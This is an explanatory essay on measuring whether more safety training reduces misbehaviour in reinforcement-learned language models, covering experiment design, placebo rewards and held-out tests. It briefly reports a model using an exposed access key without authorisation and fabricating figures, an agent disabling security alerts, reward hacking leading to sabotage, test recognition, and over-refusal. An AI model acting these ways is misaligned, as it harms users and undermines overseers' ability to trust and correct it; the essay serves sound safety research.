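# Measuring whether more safety training reduces misbehaviour in reinforcement-learned language models

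## What does it mean to measure a dose-response for misbehaviour?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes lie to users, cheat on tasks or act without permission. Developers try to train this out of them. One way is to put the model in practice settings, score its behaviour and adjust it towards whatever scored well, hoping that good behaviour will carry over to situations outside the training. A dose-response study measures whether more of this training reduces misbehaviour, and by how much.

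Suppose a developer has 50 such practice settings, which the field calls environments, and must decide whether to build 500. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from laboratories and environment suppliers. They report prices of around $20,000 for a replica of a website and about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack. At those prices, another 450 environments would cost between about $9 million and $135 million. These figures are for environments that teach skills, and a safety environment consisting of a conversation and a marking scheme may cost far less. But the developer also pays for computing, and Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 per task during training.

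Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that adding more alignment environments to its training reduced biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) on a test that was not part of the training. This is some reason to expect more environments to help, but a developer with 50 environments cannot work out from it whether the next 450 would help as much as the first 50 did, or help at all.

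### How the training works

Reinforcement learning is a loop of attempt, score and update. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating environments automatically, describes this loop for tasks with checkable answers. The training program draws a question, the model writes several candidate answers, and a checking program called a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. An update then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. Over many rounds, the model increasingly produces whatever answers the verifier accepts.

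Some widely used algorithms learn by comparing a model's attempts at the same task. Barber and Denain point out that if every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that task. When the score depends only on whether the model behaved, the model can therefore learn less from its environments as its behaviour improves. Suppose it makes eight independent attempts at each task and misbehaves 12% of the time on every task. It will behave on all eight attempts, and so learn nothing, on about 36% of tasks. If it misbehaves 4% of the time, that share rises to about 72%.

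An environment is a task setting in which a model acts and receives a score. *RLVE* (2025) defines one kind as a template, a program that generates problems to fill the template, and a verifier. In its example, the model sorts a list of numbers and raising the difficulty lengthens the list, so one environment can supply as many problems as the developer wants. Other environments are working copies of software in which the model clicks buttons or runs code.

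A safety environment works the same way, except that its score rewards desired conduct. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained a model at OpenAI partly on realistic conversations with marking schemes for traits such as truthfulness and caution. In one example, a user wants to brighten the status lights on 620 working robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which requires a firmware change. The marking scheme favours the least risky plan that works, with clear conditions for aborting and a plain statement of the remaining risk.

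In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the developer trains the model to reproduce finished example answers, rather than scoring the model's own attempts. This difference matters when interpreting the evidence, because many published dose-response curves come from supervised training, where the dose is a number of examples or of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Unlike a fixed set of examples, an environment yields different training material as the model changes, and the model may find ways of scoring well that the designer never considered.

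### Which behaviours, and how to count them

Deception means giving someone a false picture, for instance by hiding that a task failed. A model exceeds its permissions when it takes an action that its user or operator did not authorise. Financial Express, in *Self-generated prompts & deception*, describes an OpenAI model that did both when asked a routine question about earnings figures in a Californian county. The model used an exposed access key without authorisation, failed to find the figures and made some up.

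Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a large reinforcement learning run, lists public coding environments that exposed the answers. In one, the model could find the original programmers' fix in the project's version history. Sabotage means undermining work or oversight that the model is supposed to support. *Avalon-M1* links the two by citing a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that models which learned reward hacks in real coding environments went on to commit sabotage.

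Many cases fall between the definitions. OpenAI describes an agent whose user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent thought this included monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. One reader might count that as sabotage and another as an honest misreading. Experimenters therefore have to write down their rule for classifying such cases before they count anything, and apply it unchanged at every dose.

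If a model makes *n* attempts at a test and *k* of them count as misbehaviour under the rule, the misbehaviour rate is *k*/*n*. In a dose-response study, the response is this rate on tests that the model did not train on, and it applies only to those tests. Many of them are honeypot evaluations, which are constructed scenarios that offer the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. A rate of 4% in a honeypot does not mean that the model misbehaves in 4% of ordinary conversations.

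### Dose and held-out test

The dose is the amount of safety training. A developer can measure it as the number of environments, their variety, their share of all the training material, or the compute spent on them. Going from 50 environments to 500 usually changes several of these at once. Environments also differ in how many tasks they contain. According to Barber and Denain, one replica of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one, so "50 environments" could mean 50 tasks or many thousands.

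A held-out test uses scenarios, and preferably types of scenario, that the developer kept out of the training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for such tests with a well-known case. Researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Running right and seeking the coin look the same on the training levels, so only a level with the coin somewhere else can distinguish them. Similarly, a model that has learned "do not edit the test file in this sort of coding task" may get the same score in its safety environments as a model that has learned "do not cheat".

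The developer must also not use the test to choose a training method. If they try five methods and keep the one with the lowest misbehaviour rate on the test, they have fitted the method to that test, even though the model never trained on it.

No collection of tests covers everything. OpenAI says it is impossible to put a model in every possible environment, and it combines fixed tests with observation of models in use and a search for failures by other AI agents. Anthropic reports a lower misalignment rate for Claude on held-out honeypots, which it credits to a diverse set of training environments, along with documents and chat data. Claude's earlier alignment training used mostly ordinary chat.

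### What several doses add to a before-and-after comparison

Most experiments on safety training compare one dose with none. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model on 5% beneficial-trait data and 95% standard data, and compared it with a baseline trained from the same starting point with the same compute, but only on standard data. The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. This is good evidence that the 5% dose had an effect, but it doesn't show whether 1% would have done as much or 20% would have done twice as much.

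With several doses, a developer can measure the slope, which is how much misbehaviour falls with each addition. The curve may also reach a plateau, beyond which further environments bring no measurable reduction, or it may reverse. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a reversal in training on documents, without reinforcement learning. Nine models received between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of text meant to suppress misalignment, and the largest amounts did worse than moderate ones. Finally, a curve shows how many more environments the *next* reduction would take, which is the figure that the developer with 50 environments needs. The average number of environments per reduction so far can stay low long after the next reduction has come to require too many.

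The idea of a dose-response comes from toxicology. *The Emergence of the Dose–Response Concept in Biology and Medicine* (Calabrese, 2016) traces it to the 1880s, when Robert Koch timed how long anthrax spores survived in disinfectants and Hugo Schulz found that chemicals which suppressed yeast at high doses stimulated it at low ones. Drug regulators later included it in their advice on trials. According to the FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), comparing a single dose with placebo "cannot define the dose-response relationship", and a trial needs at least two doses besides the placebo.

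The analogy with drug doses is imperfect in three ways. First, a model learns from its dose. It may learn the intended lesson, how to recognise a safety scenario, or how to satisfy the marking scheme, and a larger dose gives it more practice at all of these. Second, a drug dose is a single number of milligrams, but a dose of safety training has at least the four dimensions above, so two developers with "the same" dose may share only one of them. Third, a drug trial gives each dose to many patients, but a training experiment often produces only one model per dose. Testing that model a thousand times is more like taking a thousand blood-pressure readings from one patient than taking one reading from each of a thousand patients.

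### An invented curve

Suppose a developer trains four models from the same starting point, with 0, 10, 40 and 160 safety environments, and runs them all through the same held-out test. The numbers below are invented. The last column uses a cost of $20,000 per environment.

| Safety environments | Misbehaviour rate | Reduction since previous dose | Price per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | – | – |
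| 10 | 7% | 5 points | $40,000 |
| 40 | 4% | 3 points | $200,000 |
| 160 | 4% | none | no reduction for $2.4 million |

A developer who had measured only the first and last models would have seen misbehaviour fall by two thirds and might well have ordered more environments. The two middle points show that the whole fall came from the first 40 environments. Each of the first two steps removed a similar share of the remaining misbehaviour, a little over 40%, although the second took three times as many new environments.

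All of this takes the measured rates at face value. Several things other than better conduct could bring the rate down from 12% to 4%:

- The larger doses may have come with more training overall, and the extra compute may have done the work. The FDA guideline describes the same trap in trials where every patient moves through a series of rising doses: the design cannot separate the effect of more drug from the effect of more time on it.
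- As the developer builds more environments, the chance grows that some of them closely resemble the test.
- The model may have become better at recognising tests. The direction of the resulting error is hard to guess. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", its term for a kind of reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests.
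- The model may refuse more. A model that declines half its tasks has fewer chances to cheat on them, and is also less useful.
- The misbehaviour may continue in forms that the grader misses. A score that penalises visible cheating also favours cheating that nobody can see.

The flat stretch from 40 to 160 environments is just as ambiguous. If the grader wrongly flags 4% of innocent attempts, a perfectly behaved model would score 4%, and more training could not lower that figure. Chance could also hide a continuing fall. With 200 attempts per model, 4% is eight incidents, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to nearly 8%. Or deception may have fallen while reward hacking rose, leaving the pooled rate unchanged.

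Even if the plateau is real, it could be weak evidence about safety training in general. The 120 additional environments may have been close variations on the first 40. The developer may have kept total compute fixed, so that the model practised only a quarter as much in each environment. The model may also have behaved so well in training that most tasks no longer produced a mix of good and bad attempts to learn from.

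Or the later environments may have been worse. One supplier told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling is the industry's main bottleneck, and training reports support this. *Avalon-M1* reports that 305 fixes were merged across 114 environment repositories during its run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an AI agent whose only job was to look for exploits in coding environments that the developers had already prepared, and it found many that they had not seen during training. Safety environments with such holes would reward the model for exploiting them. If a developer added 120 environments in a hurry, the damage from the flawed ones could mask real gains from the sound ones.

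## How can an experiment separate the effects of more environments, more variety and more compute?

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one attempt by the model at one task. The developer training models on 10, 40 and 160 safety environments has to decide how many episodes each environment gets. They could give every model the same total, say 16,000 episodes, or every environment the same number, say 100.

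| Environments | Episodes in each, if the total is 16,000 | Total episodes, if each environment gets 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 160 | 100 | 16,000 |

The bottom row is the same model in both designs, trained on 160 environments with 100 episodes each, but the 10-environment model it is compared with changes. When the total number of episodes is fixed, the 10-environment model gets 16 times as many episodes in each environment as the 160-environment model. If every environment gets 100 episodes instead, the 10-environment model gets only a sixteenth as much training overall. The 160-environment model could easily do better than the 10-environment model in one design and worse in the other.

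Fixing the total number of episodes suits a developer who has already paid for the computing and wants to know how many environments to spread it across. In this design, a rise in misbehaviour between 40 and 160 environments may only reflect fewer episodes in each. Giving each environment 100 episodes suits a developer who is deciding whether to buy 120 more environments and train on all of them. This design measures the combined effect of the added environments and the additional training, but it can't separate the two.

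The total number of episodes is the number of environments times the episodes in each, so no allocation can change one of these quantities while holding the other two fixed. "The effect of more environments" therefore has no definite meaning until the experimenter says what stayed fixed. Running both designs helps because it produces two models trained on ten environments, one with 1,000 episodes and one with 16,000, and the difference between them comes from the amount of training alone.

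Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, ran both designs in real reinforcement learning on visual puzzles and games. They trained for capability and measured task success, so higher scores are better. When every model got 7,680 training samples, adding environments did not steadily improve success. This could have been because each environment got fewer samples, with 384 each for 20 environments but only 48 each for 160. So they repeated the experiment with 256 samples per environment. Success on 30 held-out environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160, even though the models trained on 160 got 2.7 times as many samples. Too few samples per environment therefore can't fully explain why adding environments failed to help.

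### Variety as a third factor

Going from 40 to 160 environments probably increases their variety as well as their number. To separate the two, the developer can sort the environments into families, each with one kind of task and one kind of temptation. One family might be coding tasks in which the model could edit the tests. The developer then draws the same total number of environments from either 4 families or 16.

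In a factorial design, researchers train a model at every combination of the factors' levels. If the number of environments, their variety and the total training each have two levels, that takes eight models. The misbehaviour rates below are invented.

| Environments | Families | Rate after 4,000 episodes | Rate after 16,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 9% | 8% |
| 40 | 16 | 7% | 5% |
| 160 | 4 | 9% | 8% |
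| 160 | 16 | 7% | 4% |

The design is efficient because each comparison uses all eight models, setting the average of four against the average of the other four. Going from 4 to 16 families lowers misbehaviour by 2.75 percentage points, quadrupling the training lowers it by 1.75 points, and quadrupling the number of environments lowers it by 0.25 points. With 16,000 episodes and 40 environments, going from 4 to 16 families lowers the rate from 8% to 5%. Increasing the environments to 160 as well lowers it to 4%. A developer who made both changes at once would see only the fall from 8% to 4%, and might attribute it to the number of environments.

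The averages hide something too. Additional training removes 1 point when there are 4 families, but 2 or 3 points when there are 16. Statisticians call this an interaction, and an experiment needs all the combinations to detect it. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, shows what happens with one combination missing. The experimenters trained on 3,000 recorded attempts from 10 environments, on 3,000 from 80 environments, and on 6,000 from 80 environments. This separates the number of environments from the volume of data. But without a model trained on 6,000 attempts from 10 environments, nobody can say whether doubling the data would have helped the narrow set just as much. (They used supervised training on another model's attempts, because reinforcement learning would have been prohibitively expensive for this comparison.)

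The developer should define the families before seeing any results, and should not assume that labels capture the variety that matters. Zhu and colleagues compared two sets of 30 environments with the same training budget. They spread one set evenly over human-made categories. For the other, they had a language model list the abilities each environment required, and chose environments to cover all of them. Training on the second set gave better results on held-out single-turn tasks (21.0% against 17.9%). Even this comparison doesn't isolate variety, because they also avoided environments whose training updates pulled in opposite directions, and most of the advantage disappeared without that check.

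### A baseline with the same start and the same compute

Every model in the experiment should start from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters. Training the finished 40-environment model on another 120 environments would save money, but that model would meet the later environments only after all the earlier ones, and after more training. The effect of the number of environments would then be confounded with the effects of their order and the amount of training.

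The compute-matched baseline also starts from this checkpoint and uses the same compute on ordinary tasks. "The same compute" could mean the same number of updates or the same amount of generated text. In *RLVE*, the training program replaced every task on which all the model's attempts scored the same, because such tasks taught it nothing. In the earlier example with eight attempts per task, such a program would have to try about 156 tasks to find 100 useful ones at a misbehaviour rate of 12%, and about 360 at 4%. Two models with equal numbers of updates can therefore differ more than twofold in the amount of text they generated, and generating text takes most of the compute. The experimenter has to match either the updates or the generated text, and report the other.

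Matching total training across models also changes the mix of tasks. Suppose the developer gives each safety environment 100 episodes, then adds ordinary tasks until every model has 16,000 episodes. Safety episodes make up 6% of training at the lowest dose, 25% at the middle one and 100% at the highest. If the highest-dose model refuses too much, the cause could be its lack of ordinary tasks. A much larger total mostly solves this. With 320,000 episodes per model, the safety share runs from 0.3% to 5%, and the ordinary share only falls from 99.7% to 95%. Jagadeesh and colleagues used a 5% safety share in their compute-matched comparison.

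### A placebo for training

Unlike a compute-matched baseline, the safety-trained model was trained on safety scenarios and scored on its behaviour in them. A placebo arm separates these two effects by using the same prompts and the same amount of training, but with a neutral reward that carries no information about behaviour. Any difference between the placebo and safety-trained models then comes from the scoring, while any difference between the placebo and the baseline comes from the prompts or from the disturbance that training causes regardless of what it rewards.

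Results from capability training show why a placebo control is needed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic scoring, describes a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that gained 29.1 percentage points on a standard test when trained with correct rewards and 21.4 when trained with random ones. Someone comparing only the scores before and after training with correct rewards would have attributed the full 29.1 points to correct scoring. Random rewards did little for models from other families, or made them worse, and the gains largely vanished on a newer test. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

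*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gave language-model agents an additional training target made of correct predictions, and their success averaged 60.9% over three runs. Success averaged 61.8% when the predictions were shuffled so that they no longer matched the situation, and 70.6% when the target was random words from an unrelated vocabulary. A control with the same compute but no new target reached only 48.9%. Adding a target therefore seems to have helped, but its correctness apparently did not. A comparison with only the compute-matched control would have suggested that correctness did help.

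Choosing a neutral reward is harder than it looks:

- A constant reward would leave the placebo model almost unchanged under algorithms that compare attempts.
- Coin tosses do change the model, sometimes badly. In the small controlled setting of *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), random rewards on a broad range of prompts made outputs more random and destroyed much of the model's capability. A model in that state may be unable to carry out a deception, which would make the placebo look like an effective safety treatment.
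- Shuffled rewards are probably the best choice. The experimenter scores the attempts as usual and then redistributes the scores among attempts at the same task. Each task keeps its exact number of good and bad scores, but they no longer depend on what the model did.

Shuffling resembles the yoked control of animal research, in which one animal's actions earn rewards and its partner receives the same rewards whatever it does. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) applied this idea to copies of a language model and found that copies whose rewards had depended on their outputs learned faster afterwards. If the developer continues with other training after the safety environments, the safety-trained model and its placebo could therefore diverge because one learns faster, which is unrelated to conduct.

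The placebo also needs repeating for each starting model and each set of prompts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a model on strings of random tokens with coin-toss rewards, and adding a mathematics instruction to the strings sharply changed the outcome.

### Drawing and spacing the doses

Environments differ in quality, so a comparison between one set of 10 and an unrelated set of 40 partly reflects which environments were chosen for each. Nested subsets, in which each larger set contains the smaller ones, reduce this problem. The developer puts all the environments in random order and uses the first 10 for the lowest dose, the first 40 for the next, and so on. To keep variety constant, the developer can randomise the order within each family and take the same proportion from each.

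*RLVE* nested its training sets in this way, with 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, and tested every model on 2,500 problems from 50 held-out environments. This was again capability training. It used only one chain of subsets, so its results for the small sets depend on which environments happened to be chosen. Building several chains, each adding environments in a different random order, would show how much that choice matters. With three orders and three set sizes, the developer would train nine models plus the controls, and would need to distinguish the effect of the choice of environments from chance variation between training runs on identical environments.

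If the developer owns exactly 160 environments, every random order gives the same set at the highest dose of 160. The three models trained at that dose will probably have more similar results than the three trained on 10 environments, but this does not show how a different 160 would have done. The developer can draw the 160 from a larger pool or limit the conclusion to these particular environments.

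Doses should grow by a constant factor, as 10, 40 and 160 do. Equal steps of 50 would give 10, 60, 110 and 160, so the first step would multiply the dose by six and the last by less than one and a half. If each quadrupling removes a similar share of the remaining misbehaviour, most of the reduction would then occur between the first two doses. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) used 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 layouts, with 100 million steps of training each time. The experimenters varied object assignments and task structures separately, so each curve showed the effect of one kind of variety with the training budget fixed.

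### Fixing the endpoint in advance

The developer also has to decide beforehand when to stop training, which checkpoint to test, and which misbehaviour rate to treat as the main result. If every run continues until its score stops improving, runs with different doses of safety training will use different amounts of compute.

Picking the best checkpoint is worse, because a longer run has more chances to get a low result by luck. Suppose the developer tests each model every 500 episodes, with 200 attempts per test, and reports the lowest misbehaviour rate found. A run of 1,000 episodes has 2 checkpoints and a run of 16,000 has 32. If every checkpoint's true rate is 4%, the amount of training has no effect. Yet the lowest of 2 measurements will be around 3.2% on average, and the lowest of 32 will be around 1.5%, so misbehaviour will appear to halve.

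The simplest rule is to test the final checkpoint of every run. A developer who wants to choose among checkpoints can follow *SEAL* (2026), which trained agents to use software tools. It selected checkpoints on a separate development set, using the same procedure in all the matched conditions, and kept 400 other examples for the evaluation. If the longer run has more checkpoints, it still has more chances to produce a good one, but lucky scores on the development set don't carry over to the reported rate.

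A fixed stopping point can also end training too early. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that under their budget some environments may not have been fully trained. Testing the model at a few checkpoints chosen in advance would show whether it was still improving when training ended.

### Two confounded curves

Two safety studies from 2026 show how these problems look in practice. Neither used reinforcement learning.

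Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, varied the amount of safety data for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on data from an original set of 63,094 pairs and from a filtered set of 5,406 in which every pair contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one. They then measured how often the model gave harmful help under an attack designed to suppress refusals. They acknowledge that larger sets meant more optimisation steps, because they kept the training recipe fixed. The recipe made two passes through the data in batches of 256 pairs, so readers can estimate how many updates each model received.

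| Pairs | Updates (approximate) | Harmful help, original data | Harmful help, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1–2 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 4 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 2,000 | 16 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (original) or 5,406 (filtered) | 40 | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 63,094 | 490 | 9.9% | – |

Both curves could start flat because a few hundred examples teach a model little about safety, or equally because a model hardly changes after four updates, whatever the training data. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as practical scaling under a fixed recipe. Giving all the models 490 updates would not show which explanation is right, because the smallest set would repeat about 1,250 times and the model might memorise it.

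Comparing the two columns isolates the effect of filtering much better, because the models in each row had about the same number of pairs and updates. At around 5,000 pairs, filtering lowered the rate from 25.0% to 0.3%. That drop should be read alongside the rate of refusals on harmless test requests. In the main experiment, the same model refused 48% of them before training and 69% after training on the 5,406 filtered pairs.

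Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) encountered the problem of the changing mix in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, when they used supervised fine-tuning to teach a Brazilian-Portuguese model of 1.7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. They raised the number of harmful seed requests from 50 to 465, which produced 1,539 refusal examples, but left the general data at 200 examples, so its share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50% of harmless requests. When they kept all the refusal examples and raised the general data to 1,700 examples, bringing its share back to 48.7%, over-refusal dropped to 23.5%. Plotting the first increase in over-refusal against the number of safety examples alone would have misleadingly suggested that more safety data makes a model refuse too much.

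They then trained six models, each on 1,539 refusal examples and 280 helpful ones, and varied the share of general data from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at a 10% share to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The models refused every harmful test request at shares up to 30%, and between 87.5% and 93.8% of them at shares of 40% or more.

The large fall in over-refusal is fairly convincing, but the rise at the end is not, because it is only two additional refusals in a test of 34 harmless requests, with one training run per point. Menezes and colleagues call the result exploratory for these reasons. They also describe the share of general examples as the only variable they changed, but the amount of training changed too. The refusal and helpful examples stayed at 1,819, so a general share of 10% means about 2,000 examples in total and a share of 60% means about 4,500. With the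 same number of passes through the data, the last model received more than twice as many updates as the first. Holding the total at 3,000 examples would have removed that difference, but it would have cut the refusal and helpful examples from 2,700 to 1,200 as the general share rose.

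## What should the held-out tests contain?

Suppose a developer trains a model in chats where a scientist asks for a summary of an experiment whose last run failed, and rewards the model for reporting the failure. After training, the model also reports failures in experiments it has never seen. It may have become more honest, or it may only have learned that summaries of experiments should mention failed runs. To find out which, the developer needs tests that differ more from the training.

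| What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Instance | A different experiment with a different failure |
| Scenario family | The scientist presses the model to endorse a claim that the data contradict |
| Domain | A shop owner wants a summary of accounts that do not balance |
| Format | The model runs the experiment itself with software tools and writes the log |
| Grader | A program compares the log with the true readings, whereas a language model judged the training chats |
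| Real usage | The model continues conversations that real users have had |

The rows are ordered roughly from near to far, but each row is a separate change, so a test can combine a new domain with the old grader. If the developer changes everything at once and the improvement disappears, they won't know which change was responsible. Changing only the grader takes little extra work, because a second grader can score the transcripts the first has already scored.

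Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model on beneficial-trait conversations about health alone and tested it on other subjects. They trained another with health and science removed and tested it on health. They also point out that a test can look more distant from training than it is. A coding test and a conversation about medical evidence look different, but a model's results on both may depend on the same tendency towards honesty. Developers hope for this kind of carry-over, but because surface differences can mislead, they can best describe a test's distance by stating what they kept out of training, which other people can check.

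### An effect that faded with distance

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one intervention on a series of tests that were progressively less like its training data. The intervention was midtraining, which is training on extra text after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. This differs from training in safety environments, and the study tried only one amount of it, but few studies have such a clear sequence of tests.

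One experiment compared three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which fictional AI systems choose the aligned action. The second was trained on the same number of documents in which they choose the misaligned action, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

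| Test | Relation to the documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, first set | The documents grew out of these questions | Aligned documents did best, misaligned documents worst |
| Multiple-choice questions, second set | Drawn from a textbook on AI safety | Same order, smaller gaps |
| Seven chat tests | New scenarios with free-form answers | Aligned and misaligned documents gave similar scores on five of the seven |
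| Two groups of agent tests | The model acts, for instance on impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average |

On the chat tests, models trained on either aligned or misaligned documents did as well as or better than a model trained on neither. On one test, of concern for human well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents beat the one trained on aligned documents. Someone with only the first set of questions would have missed this and concluded that the aligned documents worked. The misaligned documents serve as a placebo control, and the results suggest that the topic of AI alignment helped, rather than the examples of good behaviour. Korbak and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but they say they have no good account of why models trained on misaligned documents sometimes did better.

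During reinforcement learning, scores on the multiple-choice questions stayed level or slipped slightly for the model with aligned documents and the model with none, while the model with misaligned documents improved and then fell back. On every chat test except one about blackmail, scores rose as reinforcement learning went on, although none of that training concerned safety. Outside the multiple-choice questions, more reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than the choice of documents. A developer who adds safety environments to a longer run could easily mistake this rise for the effect of the environments. The developer therefore has to run the far tests, as well as the near ones, on the compute-matched baseline.

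The fading has other possible explanations. The agent tests differ from the questions in difficulty and grading as well as in distance, and they may be too noisy to detect a difference of that size. A developer can check this by running each far test on two models already known to differ in the behaviour. If the test shows no difference between those models, then finding no difference between doses of safety training is only weak evidence that the doses have the same effect.

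The gains from reinforcement learning on safety data may also shrink on tests that don't come from the training data's source. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured a gain of about 20 points on new conversations from the generator that wrote their training data, but only 3.6 points on 16 tests built from real usage. Their figures imply a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 independent tests. The tests use different scales, so the comparison is rough.

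A sensible design includes at least one test of the same misbehaviour at each distance from the training environments, with a separate dose-response curve for each distance. If misbehaviour keeps falling on new instances but stops falling in new domains, the additional training is only improving performance on familiar scenarios. Anthropic has found that training on material similar to a test improved the result on that test but not on a broader audit. The developer should use the curves for the most distant tests to decide whether to buy another 450 environments.

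### Why one average score is not enough

With a ladder for each kind of misbehaviour, the developer soon has dozens of curves. Averaging them would be reasonable if the tests mostly measured the same thing, but Jagadeesh and colleagues found little overlap when they scored 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. For each pair of tests, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The mean was 0.107. When they shuffled the scores at random, the mean almost always fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the tests do have something in common.

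The first principal component, the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation between models, accounted for 28.2% of the variation. This is a real but modest increase over the 15.3% to 20.8% for shuffled scores. The shuffled figures are this high because, with only 13 models, some pattern always appears by chance.

If 32 tests have equal variance and every pair correlates at *ρ* = 0.107, their average correlates with a 33rd test at *ρ* / √((1 + 31*ρ) / 32), which is about 0.29. Jagadeesh and colleagues found almost the same figure when they left out each test in turn and predicted its results from the first component of the others. The mean correlation was 0.288, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in the models' ranks. After they removed the part of each score that tracked general capability, the correlation fell to 0.165, or under 3% of the variation. The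 average of a large suite therefore poorly predicts how a model will do on a test outside it.

Even tests of the same misbehaviour can give different results. Two tests of whether a model refuses to guess when information is missing correlated strongly with each other, but two public tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not.

These correlations come from comparing different released models. Different doses of one kind of training might change the test scores together more consistently, and random error in the tests also lowers the correlations. But an experiment with four doses is far too small to show whether scores on its own tests move together, so the developer can't assume that the average is safe to use.

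The average also depends on the mix of tests in the suite. Suppose training lowers misbehaviour by 10 points on every near test and has no effect on the far ones. The average improvement is 8 points in a suite of eight near tests and two far ones, but only 2 points in a suite of two near and eight far. Before training, the developer should choose one main test for each combination of behaviour and distance, and fix the weights for an overall score if they want one.

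### How a test leaks into training

A test can be too similar to the training data even if none of its scenarios appear there. This probably happens most often when the same language model writes the training and test scenarios, since both are then likely to share plots, phrasing and hints about the right answer. Adding training environments then gives the trained model more practice with that style. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, describes a precaution against this. Half the prompts in each fixed test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

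Using the same judge in training and testing causes a related problem. Suppose the judge mistakes a frank tone for honesty. A larger dose then teaches the model a franker tone, and measured dishonesty falls whether or not the model lies less. The error grows with the dose, so comparing with the baseline doesn't cancel it. It helps to use a test judge from another developer and to have people check a sample of transcripts at every dose. Judges may also favour transcripts from their own model family. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the older Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably better ratings to transcripts when told that Claude had written them. In Mythos Preview this bias was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale.

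Published tests can enter the text a model learns from before safety training begins. This may have happened with the mathematics model that could complete more than half of a test's problems from their openings. For a honeypot, that text may also include commentary explaining what the scenario is meant to catch. All the models in the experiment start with the same memory of this material, which would do little harm if they all used it equally, but safety training may teach a model to act on what it remembers. The error then again grows with the amount of safety training. At least some of the tests should therefore be unpublished and written after the model's training text was collected.

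Another kind of leak comes from building tests out of past failures. Suppose the baseline and the safety-trained model both misbehave 10% of the time in each of 1,000 scenarios. The baseline misbehaves in about 100 of them, and the developer makes those 100 into a test. The safety-trained model will misbehave in about 10, so misbehaviour appears to have fallen from 100% to 10%. Rerunning the baseline on the test corrects the comparison here, because it too will misbehave in about 10. But rerunning isn't enough when the baseline has weaknesses of its own, because the test over-represents them. OpenAI acknowledges that two earlier models did worse on its jailbreak prompts partly because it had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

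Such tests are still useful during development. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. A test like this shows whether a known problem is fixed, but it is a poor way to compare doses of safety training if the failures came from one of the models being compared.

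Readers need to know each test's history to judge these problems. OpenAI amended its GPT-6 Astra report six days after publication to explain which alignment tests it had built after training and how the honeypot test was related to the training. A dose-response study should include that information when first published, along with the generator and judge for every test.

### Searching for methods without overfitting

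The remaining leak comes from choosing a training method by its test score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) faced this problem on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tried around 150 methods for a typical failure. The agents mostly used fine-tuning and preference training, not safety environments.

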